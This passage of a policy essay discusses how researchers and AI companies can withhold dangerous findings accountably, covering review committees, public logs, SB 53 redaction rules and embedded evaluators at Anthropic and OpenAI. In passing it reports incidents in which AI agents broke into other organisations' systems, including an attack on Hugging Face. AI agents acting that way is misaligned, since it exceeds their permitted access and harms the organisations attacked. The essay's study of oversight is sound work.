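For the same reason, authors sometimes need to consider related work as well as their own report. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest assessing whole strands of research as well as individual papers. A paper describing a gap in the law and another describing a new AI capability may each be of little use to a plotter, but someone who reads both may see how to exploit the gap with the capability.

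## Procedures that make withholding accountable

A researcher who decides that one chapter of her report is too dangerous to publish can still announce that the chapter exists, let a critic read it, and set a date for reconsidering. Navaie, whose pilot study of ten alignment papers found that none cited independent checks, has proposed a detailed procedure for this. Without one, Navaie warns, the exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". The procedure needs some adapting for a threat model of a coup, because it was proposed for alignment research, where the sensitive material is often model weights or the prompts used to attack a system.

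### Navaie's procedure

The procedure starts from a disclosure ladder, a scale of release levels between full publication and complete withholding. Navaie's has four levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can read the work and, as far as the law allows, use its data and code |
| Public with redactions | The author removes the dangerous details and records why |
| Controlled access | Vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms |
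| Delayed release | The author announces now that the work exists and why it is private, then releases it once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

Every restriction comes with a public notice and a date or condition for reconsidering it. The ladder therefore has no level for permanently secret work, although a committee could keep renewing a restriction.

That committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. But if the research claims to reduce a catastrophic risk, the committee needs a named outsider. For research that will be used to justify a governance decision, Navaie asks for a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people.

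To restrict anything, the committee must complete and sign a written justification with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. This puts the burden of justification on whoever wants secrecy, whereas an informal norm usually puts it on whoever wants to publish.

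The committee then adds an entry to a public log. The entry lists the level, the kind of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed, but none of the withheld content. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction is still in place past its date. A new committee reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

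Navaie wants the members' names published so that critics know whom to challenge and members have a reputation to protect. Dennis Thompson similarly asked that someone be accountable for an official secret.

The proposal doesn't specify who appoints the committee or how it votes. Readers can appeal a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. The procedure also applies only to existing work, so it doesn't cover researchers who avoid a topic altogether.

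Navaie names no journal, funder or laboratory that has adopted the procedure, and lists a trial with such an organisation as the last of four steps in testing it. So far Navaie has tested only a scoring sheet for the wider code of research practice that includes the procedure. Two coders gave the same score in 83% of 24 cases, but nobody had to decide whether to withhold anything.

### A report on entrenchment

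Suppose a researcher at a small institute writes a report on how a government that already controls advanced AI could make itself almost impossible to remove. Three chapters cover the general argument, the history of long-lived regimes and a proposed safeguard. The fourth compares the existing checks on the government and explains which would fail first. She worries that this chapter would help the wrong reader.

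Because she hopes legislators will use the report, Navaie would want a standing committee with minutes. Her institute is too small to have one, so she asks a university to host it. The members are the researcher, an AI safety specialist from another organisation and a constitutional lawyer. They agree to publish the first three chapters and put the fourth under controlled access. Different readers would then see different things:

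| | The public | A vetted critic | The committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1 to 3 | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Chapter 4 | A note that it exists | Full text, under agreed terms | Full text |
| Reasons for withholding it | A sentence or two | Whatever the committee shares | The complete five-part justification |
| Record of the decision | Level, review date and names | The same | Also the minutes, including any dissent |

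The log entry might read "Chapter 4, comparison of existing safeguards. Controlled access. Next review: June 2028, or once the legislature has voted on the proposed safeguard," followed by the three names.

Suppose the critic is a historian who doubts that AI would make entrenchment much easier. She reads the fourth chapter and finds that it misinterprets how one regime fell, which makes the proposed safeguard look stronger than it is. The author can correct the chapter, but legislators who have read only the public part also need to know about the error. The access terms should let the historian publish her verdict without the details. For example, she could write that she has read the chapter and it supports the safeguard less strongly than the report claims. If the terms forbid even that, readers may take her silence for agreement.

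Navaie doesn't say whether a vetted critic would also see the completed justification. The critic should see it, because otherwise she can judge the chapter but not the decision to withhold it. She may think the committee overestimated the danger, but she can't challenge its estimate without seeing it.

### Redaction rules for companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers the redaction of AI safety documents. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The governor signed it in September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

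*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

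This resembles Navaie's second level, except that the developer decides alone. The redaction clause doesn't require an outside reviewer, an appeal process or a date for reconsideration. But keeping the full text lets an investigator check later whether the stated reason was true.

A researcher could do the same with little effort by leaving a sealed copy of her fourth chapter with a university library. She could also publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later receives the chapter can recalculate the code and confirm that she hasn't changed a word. Navaie recommends hashes for published data and software, but they work just as well for a file that is still being withheld.

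SB 53 would cover little research on power concentration, even inside a company. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count. The definition would therefore not cover a president who used obedient AI systems to entrench himself gradually and within the law.

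The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with parts of its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced ones. Navaie likewise asks more of research with higher stakes. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. A one-page form for withheld research would be just as useful, since outsiders could compare what different institutes withhold and why.

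Neither the California law nor the EU code was written for independent researchers, so neither would require a think tank to explain why it dropped a chapter about coups without saying so.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No outsider can read what a company removes under redaction rules. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Both companies' chief executives endorsed the idea after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

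Anthropic withholds some safety information for reasons similar to those of a researcher with a dangerous chapter. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine this information and share their evidence and conclusions. In October it started giving access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and METR will publish the results. Over the previous year, METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess dangers from the company's own models.

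Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is also its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In an earlier open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

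In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

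Critics objected that this was much less than an employee would get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, and said that employees are useful because they point out what outsiders have missed.

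OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of what the company promised in September.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

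Some of the arrangements used in embedded evaluations would also suit independent research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A critic who reads a private threat model should have the same right. Before reporting any results, Transluce used *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to describe what it planned to assess and what it expected to publish. This makes an unwelcome finding harder to hide, because readers know what to expect.

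Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. The entrenchment report could likewise include a claim such as "chapter 4 shows that the safeguard would block the likeliest routes", and a reviewer could report whether the chapter shows this. That would tell readers more than a statement that somebody has reviewed the chapter.

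Reviewing a chapter is also much easier than reviewing a company. METR's staff and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A critic can read a whole 40-page chapter in an afternoon, so its author has few practical excuses for giving only partial access.

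Small institutes don't face the same pressure as companies to allow outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a White House accord promising independent assessment, and newspapers were investigating their failures. Few people would notice if a small institute never let anyone review its private memos.

### Review boards without outsiders

An earlier paper by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, examined how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security experts handle dangerous information. It then recommended that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards staffed from their own safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model, and would store withheld findings in a private repository that records when each one arrived.

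Such a board has some advantages over a committee of outsiders. Its members already know the company's systems, can meet at short notice, and don't increase the number of people who hold the secret. The recorded dates could also let a scientist prove later that she had an idea first, so she would lose less by waiting.

However, everyone on the board works for the company. If the chief executive can dismiss its members, the board is a poor judge of whether to publish a paper about how he could seize power. A research institute has a milder form of the same problem when a paper criticises its main donor. Wasil and colleagues were mainly concerned with accidents, misuse and companies racing one another to build powerful AI, though they accept that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable if the leading developers aren't reasonably responsible.

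### Which procedure helps with which cost

These procedures help with different costs of secrecy. The ratings below are judgments based on how each one works, since nobody has measured its effects in this field:

| Procedure | Uncorrected error | Unaccountable decisions | Suspicion | Exclusion of newcomers and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction with a reason | Slight help | Some help | Some help | Slight help |
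| Controlled access for critics | Large help | Slight help | Some help | Some help, for those admitted |
| Committee with outsiders and written reasons | Some help | Large help | Some help | Slight help |
| Public log with names | Slight help | Large help | Some help | Slight help |
| Date for reconsideration | Some help, but late | Some help | Slight help | Some help, but late |
| Appeal to new reviewers | Some help | Large help | Some help | Some help |
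| Internal review board | Slight help | Slight help | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Large help within their remit | Some help | Some help | None |

Most of these procedures improve accountability more than they help correct errors. A committee can follow every step, publish its members' names and still approve a chapter with a serious mistake, because its job is to judge how dangerous the chapter is. A committee member who asks whether the misuse would work will sometimes find an error, but an author who wants the whole argument checked should ask a separate critic.

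None of the procedures helps newcomers much. A student can at least learn from a log that somebody has already worked on her question, and whom to ask about it, but she still can't read the answer.

### Where the procedures could fail

In a field of a few dozen people, most of those who understand a report on entrenchment will know its author. They may share her assumptions, and some will hope to work with her, so their approval would do little to reduce suspicion. It would help if someone other than the author, such as a journal editor, chose the committee and included a historian or lawyer with no career in the field.

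Appeals make the shortage worse. If a second committee of three needs at least two new members, every contested case requires at least five people. The third member could come from the original committee. Navaie's proposal doesn't prevent the author herself from taking that place. A better rule would let her give evidence to the second committee but not join it.

A log entry can create the attention hazard the author was trying to avoid. A plotter who reads an entry that mentions "weaknesses in the emergency powers law" learns where to look and, from the signatures, who has a copy. Suppose the withheld chapter would do 6 units of harm if a plotter got it. A specific entry that raises the chance of this by 5 percentage points adds 0.3 units of expected harm, and a vague one that raises it by 1 point adds 0.06. The specific entry is better only if its extra detail is worth more than 0.24 units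 to honest readers.

One alternative is to publish totals. From 2027, SB 53 requires a California agency to produce an anonymised, aggregated report on serious AI safety incidents each year. A trusted body could similarly announce that committees had withheld six chapters that year. This would protect the reviewers, but readers couldn't challenge any particular decision, and in a very small field they might guess which chapters were involved. A committee could use totals for the few cases where even a vague entry would be dangerous, and ordinary entries for the rest.

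Small groups would struggle to afford the procedure. If three reviewers spend two days each on a chapter and the paperwork takes another two, the total is eight working days. A large institute would barely notice, but an independent researcher who had to organise and pay for the review from a three-month grant of about 60 working days would lose 13% of her budget. She could avoid this by deleting the chapter and telling nobody. A procedure that makes withholding work openly much more expensive than dropping it quietly may therefore reduce the number of log entries without reducing secrecy.

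Navaie recognises that extra paperwork could favour well-funded organisations, and recommends grants and shared facilities to pay for independent checks. The proposal relaxes many duties for exploratory research, but still requires a committee for every restriction. A shared standing committee would spare small groups from finding reviewers each time, and could handle a redacted paragraph with one reviewer and a short form. But it would become a powerful gatekeeper if many groups depended on it, so its members should change regularly.

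Dates for reconsideration are easy to ignore. The author may have moved to another job by June 2028, and the committee may no longer exist. Navaie lets outsiders challenge an overdue restriction, but somebody has to remember it and care enough to complain. Automatic publication would solve this at the price of occasionally releasing something dangerous. Suppose that by the review date there is an 80% chance that the chapter is safe and worth 1 unit to the public, and a 20% chance that it would still do 6 units of harm. Automatic publication then has an expected value of

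0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4

This is worse than leaving the chapter private, which is worth 0. A review that reliably told the two cases apart would be worth 0.8, but the committee would be doing the work for the public's benefit rather than its own. A funder could motivate the author to act by withholding the last payment until the review takes place. The log could also mark the restriction as overdue, and the author could agree not to cite the chapter in policy advice until someone has reviewed it.

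Controlled access depends on who vets the readers. Navaie's proposal doesn't specify how to choose the outsiders. If the author chooses them, she may admit friendly readers and reject hostile ones, much as OpenAI can approve the members of an assessor's team. She may even have an honest reason to do so, because a reader who thinks the field exaggerates the danger of publication has less reason to keep a chapter secret and may seem more likely to leak it.

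To guard against this, vetters should consider only an applicant's record of keeping confidences and any conflicts of interest. Critics could also nominate one of their own to read the chapter, and the log could record how many people asked for access and how many were refused. Requiring a record of keeping confidences would still exclude students, who have seldom been trusted with confidential material, unless an experienced researcher vouched for them.
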